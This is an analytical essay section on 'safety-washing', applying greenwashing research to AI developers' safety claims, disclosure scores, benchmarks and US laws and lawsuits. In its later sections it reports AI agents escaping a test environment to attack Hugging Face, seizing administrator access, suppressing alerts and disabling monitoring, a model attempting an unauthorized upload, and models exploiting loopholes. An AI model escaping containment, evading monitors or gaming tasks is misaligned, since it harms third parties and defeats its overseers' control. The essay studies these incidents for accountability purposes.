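The simplest alternative to bias is that managers greenwash because they benefit from it. Dong, Yang and Chen (2026), in *Benefits of hypocrisy*, examined 12,312 annual observations of listed Chinese firms from 2010 to 2022. A one-point rise in a firm's greenwashing score was associated with about 1.1 percent higher executive pay. The link was stronger at private firms and at firms that paid executives partly in shares. The paper's printed formula would make every score positive, but its reported scores range from −2.7 to 3.4, so Dong and colleagues apparently used the usual calculation, disclosure minus performance.

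A raise of about 1 percent is a poor reason to risk a scandal unless exposure is very unlikely. The result also doesn't show whether executives believed their own claims, because an honest optimist whose claims attract investors would get the same raise as a liar. And since a firm's score rises when it publishes more data, the raise might partly reward fuller reporting.

Vanity may also lead a CEO to greenwash. A CEO who craves admiration may promote her firm's environmental record even when she fully understands the risks. Petrenko, Aime, Ridge and Hill (2016) found that firms with narcissistic CEOs did more in the name of social responsibility, while Tang, Qian, Chen and Shen (2015) found that firms with CEOs prone to hubris did less. In the soil study, firms whose chairman and CEO had longer published résumés also had higher greenwashing scores, which the Xiamen team interprets as a sign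 of self-promotion. But a firm that publishes long résumés may publish more about everything, including the environment, which would also raise its score.

Motivated reasoning falls between honest error and deceit. People who want to reach a conclusion tend to look for reasons to accept it and to question evidence against it. A manager whose bonus depends on a campaign might read a favourable emissions estimate once but send an unfavourable one back for checking. She sincerely believes the claim, but might not have believed it without the bonus. Motivated reasoning explains Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg's survey as well as optimism does, since the entrepreneurs had a strong motive to believe in their own businesses and judged similar ones less optimistically.

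These explanations predict different private beliefs and different responses to incentives.

| Explanation | Manager's private estimate of the risk | Effect of a larger bonus on that estimate | When a promised clean-up falls due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic bias | Too low | None | She starts it, but it takes longer or costs more than she expected |
| Hyperbolic discounting | May be accurate | None | She postpones it, contrary to her own plan |
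| Motivated reasoning | Too low | Falls further | She finds reasons to think it unnecessary |
| Calculated deceit | Accurate | None | She never intended to do it |

An experiment could separate some of these explanations. Researchers could ask managers to estimate the chance that a regulator will challenge a particular claim, pay them for accuracy, and tell half of them beforehand that they will earn a bonus if the claim runs. If the managers offered the bonus give lower estimates than the others, they are engaging in motivated reasoning. If both groups' estimates are equally far below the true rate, ordinary optimism is more likely. If both groups are accurate and the managers offered the bonus still choose to publish, they are taking a calculated risk.

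The studies of overconfident and short-sighted executives can't make these distinctions, because they compare firms' records, which don't show what a manager expected when she approved a claim. Internal documents sometimes provide the missing evidence. An email in which a manager admits that a claim is false suggests deceit, while a budget that she approved and then deferred three years in a row looks more like present bias. Such documents usually become public only through lawsuits and investigations, so they overrepresent managers who got caught.

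## What would count as greenwashing about AI safety, and can it be measured?

Applied to AI safety, the 2011 definition would cover any developer that performs poorly on safety and communicates positively about it. A company that tests a model hastily, releases it with weak safeguards and publishes a page about its commitment to safety would be greenwashing in this sense, whether or not it meant to mislead. A company with equally weak safeguards that said nothing about safety would be equivalent to a silent brown firm.

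The term "safety-washing" differs slightly from the translated definition. It means presenting an AI company, product or research project as safer, or more concerned with safety, than it is. This includes exaggeration by a careful developer, which the translated definition leaves out. That definition does cover a careless developer that truthfully announces one small improvement, like the heavy polluter that advertises a real 5 percent cut in emissions.

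### Machinewashing and safety-washing

Business ethicists have extended the 2011 framework to misleading corporate claims about AI ethics, which they call "machinewashing". They use nearly the same drivers and consider uncertain regulation the most important, because a company can announce ethical principles without legal risk if no law defines what the principles require. They argue by analogy and offer the extension as a starting point for research.

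Their account widens the range of things that can mislead to include setting up an ethics board that achieves nothing, or lobbying against regulation while publicly endorsing ethical AI. They also point out features of AI that make claims harder to check. The Department of Energy could test an LG refrigerator without LG's help, but outsiders usually need a developer's cooperation to examine how its system works. The developer can also update the system, so a claim that was true when made may be false a month later. However, these ethicists define machinewashing as a strategy, which leaves out the accidental cases that Delmas and Burbano included.

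Writers on AI safety who use the word "safety-washing" are more concerned with the field itself. As more money and talent flow into safety research, more people, including start-ups and individual researchers, have a reason to describe their work as safety research. One critic gave the example of a company that trained AI models to operate other software and called this the safest path to general intelligence, but admitted to knowing the company's plans only from its website.

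These writers also describe tactics that don't require false statements, such as working on whichever safety problem is most convenient or publicizing a safety team that has little power. They add that publicity can mislead prospective employees, an audience that greenwashing research mostly neglects. Someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI may be persuaded by a company's publicity that it is careful, and take a job there even though the company is increasing those risks.

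### Where the comparison strains

AI safety has no measure equivalent to tons of carbon dioxide. A regulator can calculate a power plant's yearly emissions from the fuel the plant burns. The worst harms feared from AI are rare or have never happened, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety. Suppose one developer runs a 1 percent risk of catastrophe each year and another runs a 10 percent risk. The first has a 95 percent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe and the second has a 59 percent chance, so if neither had one, nobody could confidently tell which developer was safer.

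Observers therefore have to judge a developer's precautions, and they disagree about which ones work. Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Security practices in AI development*, argue that practices such as red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) have made safety claims acceptable even though they cannot guarantee that a model is trustworthy. If they are right, a company may run every test it knows of and still make safety claims that are more confident than the evidence justifies.

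The definition also depends on what counts as "poor" performance, so two people could agree on every fact about the companies and still disagree about which ones are greenwashing. Someone who thinks that nobody yet knows how to control very advanced AI would call every developer a poor performer, and would accuse any that praised its own safety work of greenwashing. Someone who compares developers with each other would accuse only the worst.

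AI companies also publicize the dangers of their own technology, which polluters seldom do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written a second essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", according to thezvi's AI newsletter *AI #197*. Such warnings look like the negative communication that Delmas and Burbano left out of their typology.

But a company that warns about AI in general is not admitting any fault of its own. Saying "Our models may soon be dangerous" also advertises how powerful the models are and makes the company's precautions sound more valuable. "We released this model before we had finished testing it" would be negative communication in Delmas and Burbano's sense. Warnings can also be sincere, and they can hurt the company if they lead to regulation, so the wording alone doesn't show why a company issued one.

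Finally, a claim may concern a model, a company or a research project, and each needs different evidence.

| Subject | Invented claim | What would make it misleading | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | "Our safest model yet" | It behaves no better than the last one | Independent tests of both models |
| Company | "Safety comes first here" | Safety staff cannot delay a release | Records of internal decisions |
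| Research project | "This work makes AI safer" | It mainly makes AI more capable | Its effects on both safety and capability |

Even two models from one company can differ greatly in safety. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes tests by Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was the hardest model to hijack with malicious instructions hidden in the material it was processing, and attackers succeeded only 2.3 percent of the time. A different test measured how often models exploit loopholes instead of doing a task properly, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did so 62.8 percent of the time. Someone could use the same set of results to support or refute a claim that Google's models are safe.

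### Scoring what companies publish

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing their models, securing them and reporting their limitations. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored all 480 answers and agreed on 363, and the team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points, and Apple lowest, with four. The average was 53 percent.

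These scores measure disclosure, because Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. A zero could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had published nothing, and only one of the eight commitments required publication.

Most companies, for example, scored zero for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company may have good reason to keep its defences secret. The average score is also unclear, because the paper gives 17 percent in one place and 22.9 percent in another. The paper gives the software company Palantir zero in one part and full marks in another, which would exactly account for the difference.

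A company could also earn a point while its conduct undermined the commitment. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that made no audio or image generators still got credit for the commitment to mark AI-generated audio and images. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems. A high score therefore shows that a company has documented its work well, which a careless developer could also do.

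### Grading companies on wider evidence

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, includes more evidence about conduct. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using published documents, news reports, test results and companies' survey answers up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

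The index still mixes disclosure with conduct, and ten of its indicators concern information sharing. But it can reveal contradictions that a search of company websites would miss. For example, Meta's written whistleblowing policy scored reasonably well, but the Future of Life Institute thinks Meta undermined it by enforcing an agreement not to criticize the company. The institute also reports that reassuring public messages from the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. This is the closest the index comes to finding greenwashing, but it is based on judgement and is not scored separately.

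The index also records broken or weakened promises. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the index's finding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development. A company that openly withdraws a pledge it was going to break would score better on a measure of decoupling, because the gap between its words and its conduct closes, but it would be no safer.

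One might try to calculate a greenwashing score from the grades, as Yu, Luu and Chen did with ESG ratings. The table shows each company's grade for information sharing minus its grade for existential safety, which concerns threats to humanity as a whole. The fourth column uses the index's own point values for letter grades, such as 3.3 for a B+ and 1.3 for a D+. The last column standardizes both grades before subtracting.

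| Company | Information sharing | Existential safety | Simple difference | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B+ | D+ | 2.0 | +0.2 |
| OpenAI | B− | D+ | 1.4 | −0.4 |
| Google DeepMind | B− | D | 1.7 | +0.1 |
| Meta | D+ | F | 1.3 | +0.4 |
| Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI | D | F | 1.0 | +0.1 |
| DeepSeek and Mistral | D− | F | 0.7 | −0.2 |

Anthropic is the worst greenwasher by the simple difference, although no company scored higher in either area. Meta is the worst by the standardized difference, and DeepSeek and Mistral, which had the lowest overall grades, don't count as greenwashers at all. Both calculations count openness as boasting, which is also why the original measure is unreliable.

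The Future of Life Institute is also an advocate. It designed the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and it launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, according to the news list in its *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments*. Its grades may still be accurate, but it keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

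### Testing the models

Developers often support safety claims with benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing models. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined whether safety benchmarks measured safety or just general ability. They combined models' scores on tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71 percent of the variation in those test scores among 26 chat models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100 percent means the more capable model always scores as safer, and −100 percent means it always scores as less safe.

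| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizing everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −31.4% |
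| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to capability. A developer could raise its scores on these simply by training a larger model, then present the improvement as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for citing one part of a bias test as a safety measure, although the test's creators had included that part only as a comparison.

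Such a claim can be true even when the correlation is high. If larger models repeat fewer misconceptions, their users benefit. The claim misleads if the company credits the improvement to a special safety effort. It also misleads if the company implies that overall risk has fallen, because the same growth in capability gave models more knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

The 2024 correlations come from models that have since been replaced, and the pattern may not hold for newer ones. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) audits safety tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. It reports a correlation between capability and safety of −0.45 among its original 21 models but 0.07 among the 19 it added later. Whether more capable models look safer thus depends partly on which models researchers choose.

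Many benchmarks also have a weak basis. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that only 38 percent use definitions based on an established framework, regulation or social standard, and that 68 percent test a single exchange rather than a longer conversation. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) found that 34 of 40 tests of agents' behaviour were run in isolated test environments. Benchmarks can show how a model behaves under test, but not whether its developer would delay a release after a bad result.

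### Has anyone tested the drivers on AI companies?

No published study appears to test the framework's drivers on AI companies. The business ethicists who applied the framework to AI used the drivers to pose questions for later research. AI safety researchers mostly study models, not the organizations that build them. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), only about 1 percent of 2,182 AI safety papers from 2020 to 2025 studied people.

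The most relevant evidence may come from interviews and surveys of people who work at technology companies. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 studies of how these people interpret and carry out responsible AI work. Such studies could reveal weak incentives or poor communication between teams, but to test whether these problems drive greenwashing, researchers would also have to check whether companies that have them exaggerate more.

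Measuring greenwashing about AI safety requires checking what developers do, such as whether they finish promised tests before a release, using evidence that the companies do not select themselves. Outside auditors could collect this evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body has given frontier AI developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. The audits will help researchers only if the findings become public.

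The small number of companies is a further obstacle. Marquis and Toffel had data on 4,750 firms, whereas the *AI Safety Index* covers nine, far too few to separate the effects of thirteen drivers. Researchers might do better to compare promises instead of companies, since each company makes many. They could collect every promise to test a model before release, check which ones the companies kept, and see whether companies broke more when a rival had just released a model.

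## Do the external drivers apply to frontier AI developers?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In November, California sued OpenAI over the attack, and its case comes close to an accusation of greenwashing about safety. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, when it was breaking its internal policies and had ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped.

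An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said the company had since published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

### California's law on frontier AI

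Delmas and Burbano blamed greenwashing partly on a shortage of laws against it. California passed such a law for frontier AI, SB 53, in September 2025. It applies to anyone who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a model, they must summarize its risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators took part, though SB 53 doesn't require them to use any.

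SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or how the developer manages that risk. It bars large developers from misstating how well they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt only if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly repeats a wrong figure could therefore still break the law if it should have checked. The reasonableness requirement gives companies a reason to catch mistakes by staff who believe what they write, which a ban on deliberate lies alone would not.

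The penalties are small. A large developer risks up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, that is 0.2 percent. The false claim worth $2 million in the earlier example would be profitable even if the company were certain to pay the maximum for one violation. The ban on false statements also applies to smaller frontier developers, but the law's penalty clause mentions only large ones.

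The ban also covers a narrow range of claims. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. These include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A false claim that a chatbot is safe for children would normally fall outside the ban.

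Another weakness is that each developer writes its own framework and can comply by keeping weak promises. Because breaking a promise violates the law, SB 53 could reduce decoupling by leading developers to promise less, much as a brown firm can stop greenwashing by no longer talking about its environmental performance. A developer can also change its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

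Legislators softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, they cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, added the good-faith exception, and dropped the requirement that developers publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Developers now send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential.

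That last change matters for cases like the Hugging Face attack, which began in internal testing. A developer's public framework must explain how it manages the risks of using its own models, but the public can't see the assessments that would help show whether it does.

SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but not every case of a model escaping its developer's control qualifies. If nobody is hurt and no catastrophe follows, the developer must report the escape only if the model used deception to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, the deception materially increased catastrophic risk, and it did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. An AI agent could hack another company without meeting those conditions.

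### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from another law firm. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will enforce some duties, and the attorney general will enforce others. The office can also write rules, so the act's requirements may become more specific.

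New York also cut its maximum penalties by nine-tenths, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer up to $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one up to $3 million instead of $30 million. A summary in the National Law Review, which may describe an earlier version of the act, lists a ban on knowingly false statements in the documents the act requires. Such a ban would not cover advertisements or honest mistakes.

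The New York law could lead AI developers to moderate their claims even before it takes effect, as British companies seem to have done with their environmental claims once they could anticipate the 2013 emissions law. Nobody appears to have compared AI developers' claims before and after the New York law passed.

### Lawsuits under general consumer law

The caption of California's complaint against OpenAI cites two broader laws instead of SB 53: the Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a law on public nuisances, which harm a whole community. The state wants a court to order changes at OpenAI, take away any profits from the alleged misconduct, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

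The total would depend on how the court counts violations. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, which would together pay $5,000 if one misleading statement counted as one violation, or $5 billion if it counted as a separate violation for each of a million readers.

Other states have sued over ChatGPT. In June 2026, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for deceptive practices and fraudulent misrepresentation, among other claims (PPC Land, 2026). In October, eight more states sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading consumers about how safe ChatGPT was. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) notes that each state sued in its own courts. The eight courts may therefore disagree about what a company means when it calls a chatbot safe.

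The FTC, whose weak enforcement was central to Delmas and Burbano's argument, is also investigating. It confirmed on September 30, 2026 that it was examining possible "unfair or deceptive acts" across the industry, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for information about their marketing materials, security incidents and safeguards, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. The FTC could use this information to compare what the companies said with what happened.

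The table lists the main American measures. It also includes a voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September.

| Measure | Subject | Possible sanction | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Disclosure and false statements about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation | Enacted September 2025 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect January 2027 |
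| Florida's suit against OpenAI | ChatGPT's safety and claims about it | Up to $10,000 per violation, damages, court orders | Filed June 2026 |
| Eight states' suits against OpenAI | ChatGPT's safety and claims about it | Civil penalties, court orders | Filed October 2026 |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Safety of testing and claims about it | $2,500 per defendant per violation, loss of profits, court orders | Filed November 2026 |
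| FTC inquiry | Unfair or deceptive acts | Can lead to civil penalties | Demands sent October 2026 |
| White House accord | Companies' internal controls | None | Signed September 2026 |

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the accord, which commits them to "robust internal controls". President Trump said it was "morally" binding. A company can advertise that it signed, and it risks no penalty under the accord itself if it changes nothing. But it might break a law against deceptive advertising if it falsely told customers that it was following the accord.

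### Is the law still lax and uncertain?

Regulation is still uncertain. The lawsuits have not yet established when an assurance about internal testing deceives the public, or how to count violations. The state laws also may not last. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, as CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* notes. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

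"Lax" describes the regulation less well than it did before June 2026. Ten states have sued OpenAI, and a coalition of 15 has demanded information about the Hugging Face attack. The FTC inquiry is the first official US enforcement action to examine AI agents that escape control, according to Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*. California also has a binding agreement with OpenAI from the company's 2025 restructuring. The agreement requires an internal committee to review each model's safety, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report.

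But most of this activity followed a public attack or reports of harm to users. A developer that exaggerates its safeguards and has no visible accident is in much less danger. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance of a visible accident, and investigators would then have a 50 percent chance of discovering its false safety claim. The chance of exposure is 2.5 percent, so a false claim worth $2 million is profitable unless exposure would cost more than $80 million.

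Enforcement of this kind gives developers a reason to prevent accidents, but also a reason to hide them. It does little to make developers correct a false claim before anything goes wrong.

The governments enforcing these laws also benefit from the industry. California sued OpenAI even though AI-related venture capital in the state reached $366 billion in 2026 and helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The FTC's chairman belongs to a White House task force that, in Engadget's view, seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it.

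The evidence so far shows that regulation was weak until recently and is still unsettled, but not that this caused developers to exaggerate. Counting their safety statements before and after SB 53 would be misleading, because the law requires them to publish more. Researchers could instead compare companies' claims about catastrophic risk, which SB 53 covers, with the same companies' claims about matters it doesn't cover, such as bias. If only the claims about catastrophic risk became more accurate after the law took effect, SB 53 would be a plausible cause.

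### What outsiders can see

According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. Hugging Face could detect the intrusion in its own systems without OpenAI's permission, but victims notice only the failures that affect them. The complaint also says that agents broke into OpenAI's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. People outside the company might not have noticed that break-in.

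OpenAI told Attorney General Rob Bonta that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta has called these "80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported them itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The figure also can't show whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents.

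Much of what the public knows about the attack comes from reports that depended on OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI published its own technical report and says it also commissioned and published an independent one, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. Outsiders could hardly have reconstructed what the agents did without OpenAI's records. But a company that commissions an investigation can usually influence who conducts it and which records they see, so the resulting report is better evidence when it reveals a failure than when it finds none.

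The legal power to demand documents doesn't guarantee access to them. California says OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. If the state is right, a prosecutor with this power, which journalists and nonprofit testers lack, still couldn't find out how many incidents there had been or what happened in each.

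| Monitor | What it can see | What it needs from the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Victim of an attack | Traces in its own systems | Nothing |
| Customer or rival with access to a model | How that model behaves | Access to the model |
| Investigator the developer commissions | Internal records | Permission and the records themselves |
| Employee who works on safety | Some internal tests and decisions | A job, and protection from retaliation |
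| Prosecutor or regulator | Documents it can legally demand | Compliance, or a court order to enforce it |
| Journalist | Public documents and what sources reveal | Often nothing, but internal facts require a source |

Rivals can be useful monitors because they have the skill to test a model and a reason to publicize its faults. For example, The Vanguard USA reports that the AI company Cohere said Alibaba's Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a test that was supposed to be isolated. Cohere competes with Alibaba, so its account needs independent confirmation. But rivals can rarely observe a model before its release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

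Employees know more about internal testing than any outsider. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who handle safety risks and report a substantial catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or managers with the power to investigate. The section does not mention journalists, and legislators removed contractors from it before passing the bill.

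The public will learn little from the reports. From January 2027, state agencies must publish anonymized annual summaries of the incidents and employee reports they have reviewed. A researcher might learn that developers reported 12 serious incidents in a year, but still be unable to compare any company's publicity with its record.

### Did exposure change what OpenAI said?

OpenAI called the attack a "warning shot" and said that highly capable agents without proper safeguards could now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no human had directed. This is negative communication, not just a general warning about AI, because OpenAI admitted that its own agents had attacked another company.

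One explanation, from Lyon and Maxwell's model, is that a company whose failure is already public has less to lose by discussing it and may look worse if it publicizes only its successes. OpenAI announced the attack on July 21 and kept publishing unfavourable information afterwards. In October it reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring.

The attorney general then cited that October report in the complaint. If developers conclude that frank reports help prosecutors sue them, they may publish less, as some firms do in Lyon and Maxwell's model. Mandatory disclosure reduces this problem, but SB 53 keeps much of the information about internal testing confidential.

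After the attack, OpenAI also made new safety claims, promising more isolated testing environments and saying it was investing significantly more in stopping misbehaving agents quickly. Outsiders can't easily check either claim. Exposure may have made OpenAI more open about its failures and also led it to make more promises, but one company's statements after one attack don't show how monitoring affects the industry. A better test would compare developers that had public incidents with similar developers that had none, but there are very few of either.

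### Who rewards safety, and who rewards speed?

Parents are a likely audience for safety claims. According to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, eight states accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as a safe tool suitable for young people without adequately disclosing its risks. If the states are right, OpenAI made safety claims to customers who had reason to value them. That wouldn't show how many customers the claims attracted, or whether OpenAI would have made fewer such claims if parents had cared less about safety.

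The wider public is worried about AI. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* cites a poll in which 64 percent of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. About 80 percent thought it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. But people who hold these views may still use whichever chatbot works best.

Businesses may want a model that is both powerful and well controlled. OpenAI gave some security customers access to GPT-6 Cyber after the model found 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser. Finding such flaws helps a company defend its software, but an agent with this ability is more dangerous if it escapes. A developer selling such a model gains by advertising both its power and its safeguards, although buyers can easily test only its power.

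About half of the $366 billion in California venture capital was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, so investors have not avoided frontier developers. That total doesn't show whether investors valued safety, speed or something else, since both companies advertise their safety work and release powerful models. To separate these motives, researchers would have to observe how investors responded when a developer delayed a model for safety reasons and its rivals did not.

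Safety also matters to the people who build the models. The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees who saw a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in the very near term. Employees with such fears may prefer to work for a developer with a good safety record, which would give companies a reason to exaggerate their own. But the complaint doesn't say whether the fears affected where anyone worked.

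Developers can also present speed as a way to improve safety. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have argued that the world will be safer if power is "broadly distributed" and more people can help make society resilient to AI. They compared this to making cars safer through better roads, seat belts and traffic laws instead of stopping people from driving. They may be right that wide access helps defenders prepare. But the argument also favours selling the product widely, so outsiders can't tell from it whether the company put safety or sales first.

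The comparison with cars doesn't cover the risk that the Hugging Face attack exposed, either. At least one of the models involved had not been released, so the danger came from the developer's own testing. Seat belts and traffic laws also worked partly because governments enforced them, whereas the White House accord relies on companies to regulate themselves.

### Selling shares to the public

OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public when the eight states sued it in October, according to Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. A share sale increases the reward for a good safety reputation. If a developer sells shares worth $10 billion, a false safety claim that raises the price by 1 percent earns it an extra $100 million. If the chance of exposure is 10 percent, the claim is profitable on average unless exposure would cost the company $1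 billion or more.

A share sale also makes it riskier for a developer to be caught making misleading claims, because US securities law lets investors sue a company over materially false statements in its offering documents. Those documents must describe serious risks to the business, so lawyers have a reason to insist on warnings that a marketing department would leave out. Under SB 53, a fall in share price doesn't count as property damage, so the law would not help investors recover their losses.

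Researchers could use the offering documents to compare how a company describes its risks to investors with how it describes the same risks to customers at about the same time. If the company warned investors that its safeguards might fail but told customers that they were robust, this would be unusually clear evidence of selective disclosure. Private funding rounds produce few public documents of this kind, so nobody can yet make that comparison for OpenAI.

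### Do rivals copy the substance?

Frontier developers have adopted similar commitments, but not necessarily to the same standard. California's legislators wrote in SB 53 that major developers had already voluntarily made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The commitments may be similar because developers copied one another, or because they were all responding to the same worries about AI or the same threat of regulation.

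The White House accord is poor evidence of imitation because the signatories joined at a single event. The response to Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown is slightly better evidence because one company's chief executive spoke first. Altman and Elon Musk, who leads the SpaceX AI business, agreed with him on social media, according to Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks*. Jensen Huang disagreed. He is the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips to AI developers and might lose sales in a slowdown.

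A developer can easily agree with a rival on social media, but if it slows down alone, it could lose customers to a company that only promised to slow down. OpenAI did pause training after an agent bypassed several safeguards, but that incident explains the pause without OpenAI having imitated a rival. Better evidence of imitation would be an expensive safeguard that one developer adopted for its own reasons and its rivals then adopted without a new law or accident to prompt them.

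SB 53 will make such cases harder to find. Large developers must now publish frameworks whether or not their rivals do, and must explain how they take account of "industry-consensus best practices". The second requirement could spread a good safeguard after a few companies adopt it, but it could also let developers comply with a weak safeguard if most of them use it.

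## Do the organizational and individual drivers apply to frontier AI developers?

Frontier AI developers publish little about how they reward their staff, settle disagreements or pass on bad news. Most of what outsiders know comes from court testimony, parliamentary hearings, company policies and statements by employees. This evidence covers OpenAI much better than its rivals, because more prosecutors and politicians have investigated it. Other developers may have the same problems without anyone having found them.

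### What employees gain

Delmas and Burbano worried about companies that reward staff for green publicity. No public document appears to show whether any frontier developer pays marketers for safety claims or managers for releasing models on time. But many employees own shares. Guggenheim (2026), in *AI & Tech Brief*, describes many people at OpenAI and Anthropic as "soon-to-be billionaires and decamillionaires".

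Shares differ from a publicity bonus because they lose value if a scandal hurts the company. Suppose an employee owns $20 million of shares, a false safety claim would raise their value by 1 percent, and there is a 10 percent chance of exposure, which would cut their value by 15 percent. She would gain $200,000 from the claim but lose an expected $300,000, so she has a financial reason to object to it. If she can sell half her shares at the higher price before anyone checks the claim, her expected loss falls to $150,000 and she comes out ahead on average. The rules on when staff may sell could therefore matter as much as how many shares they own.

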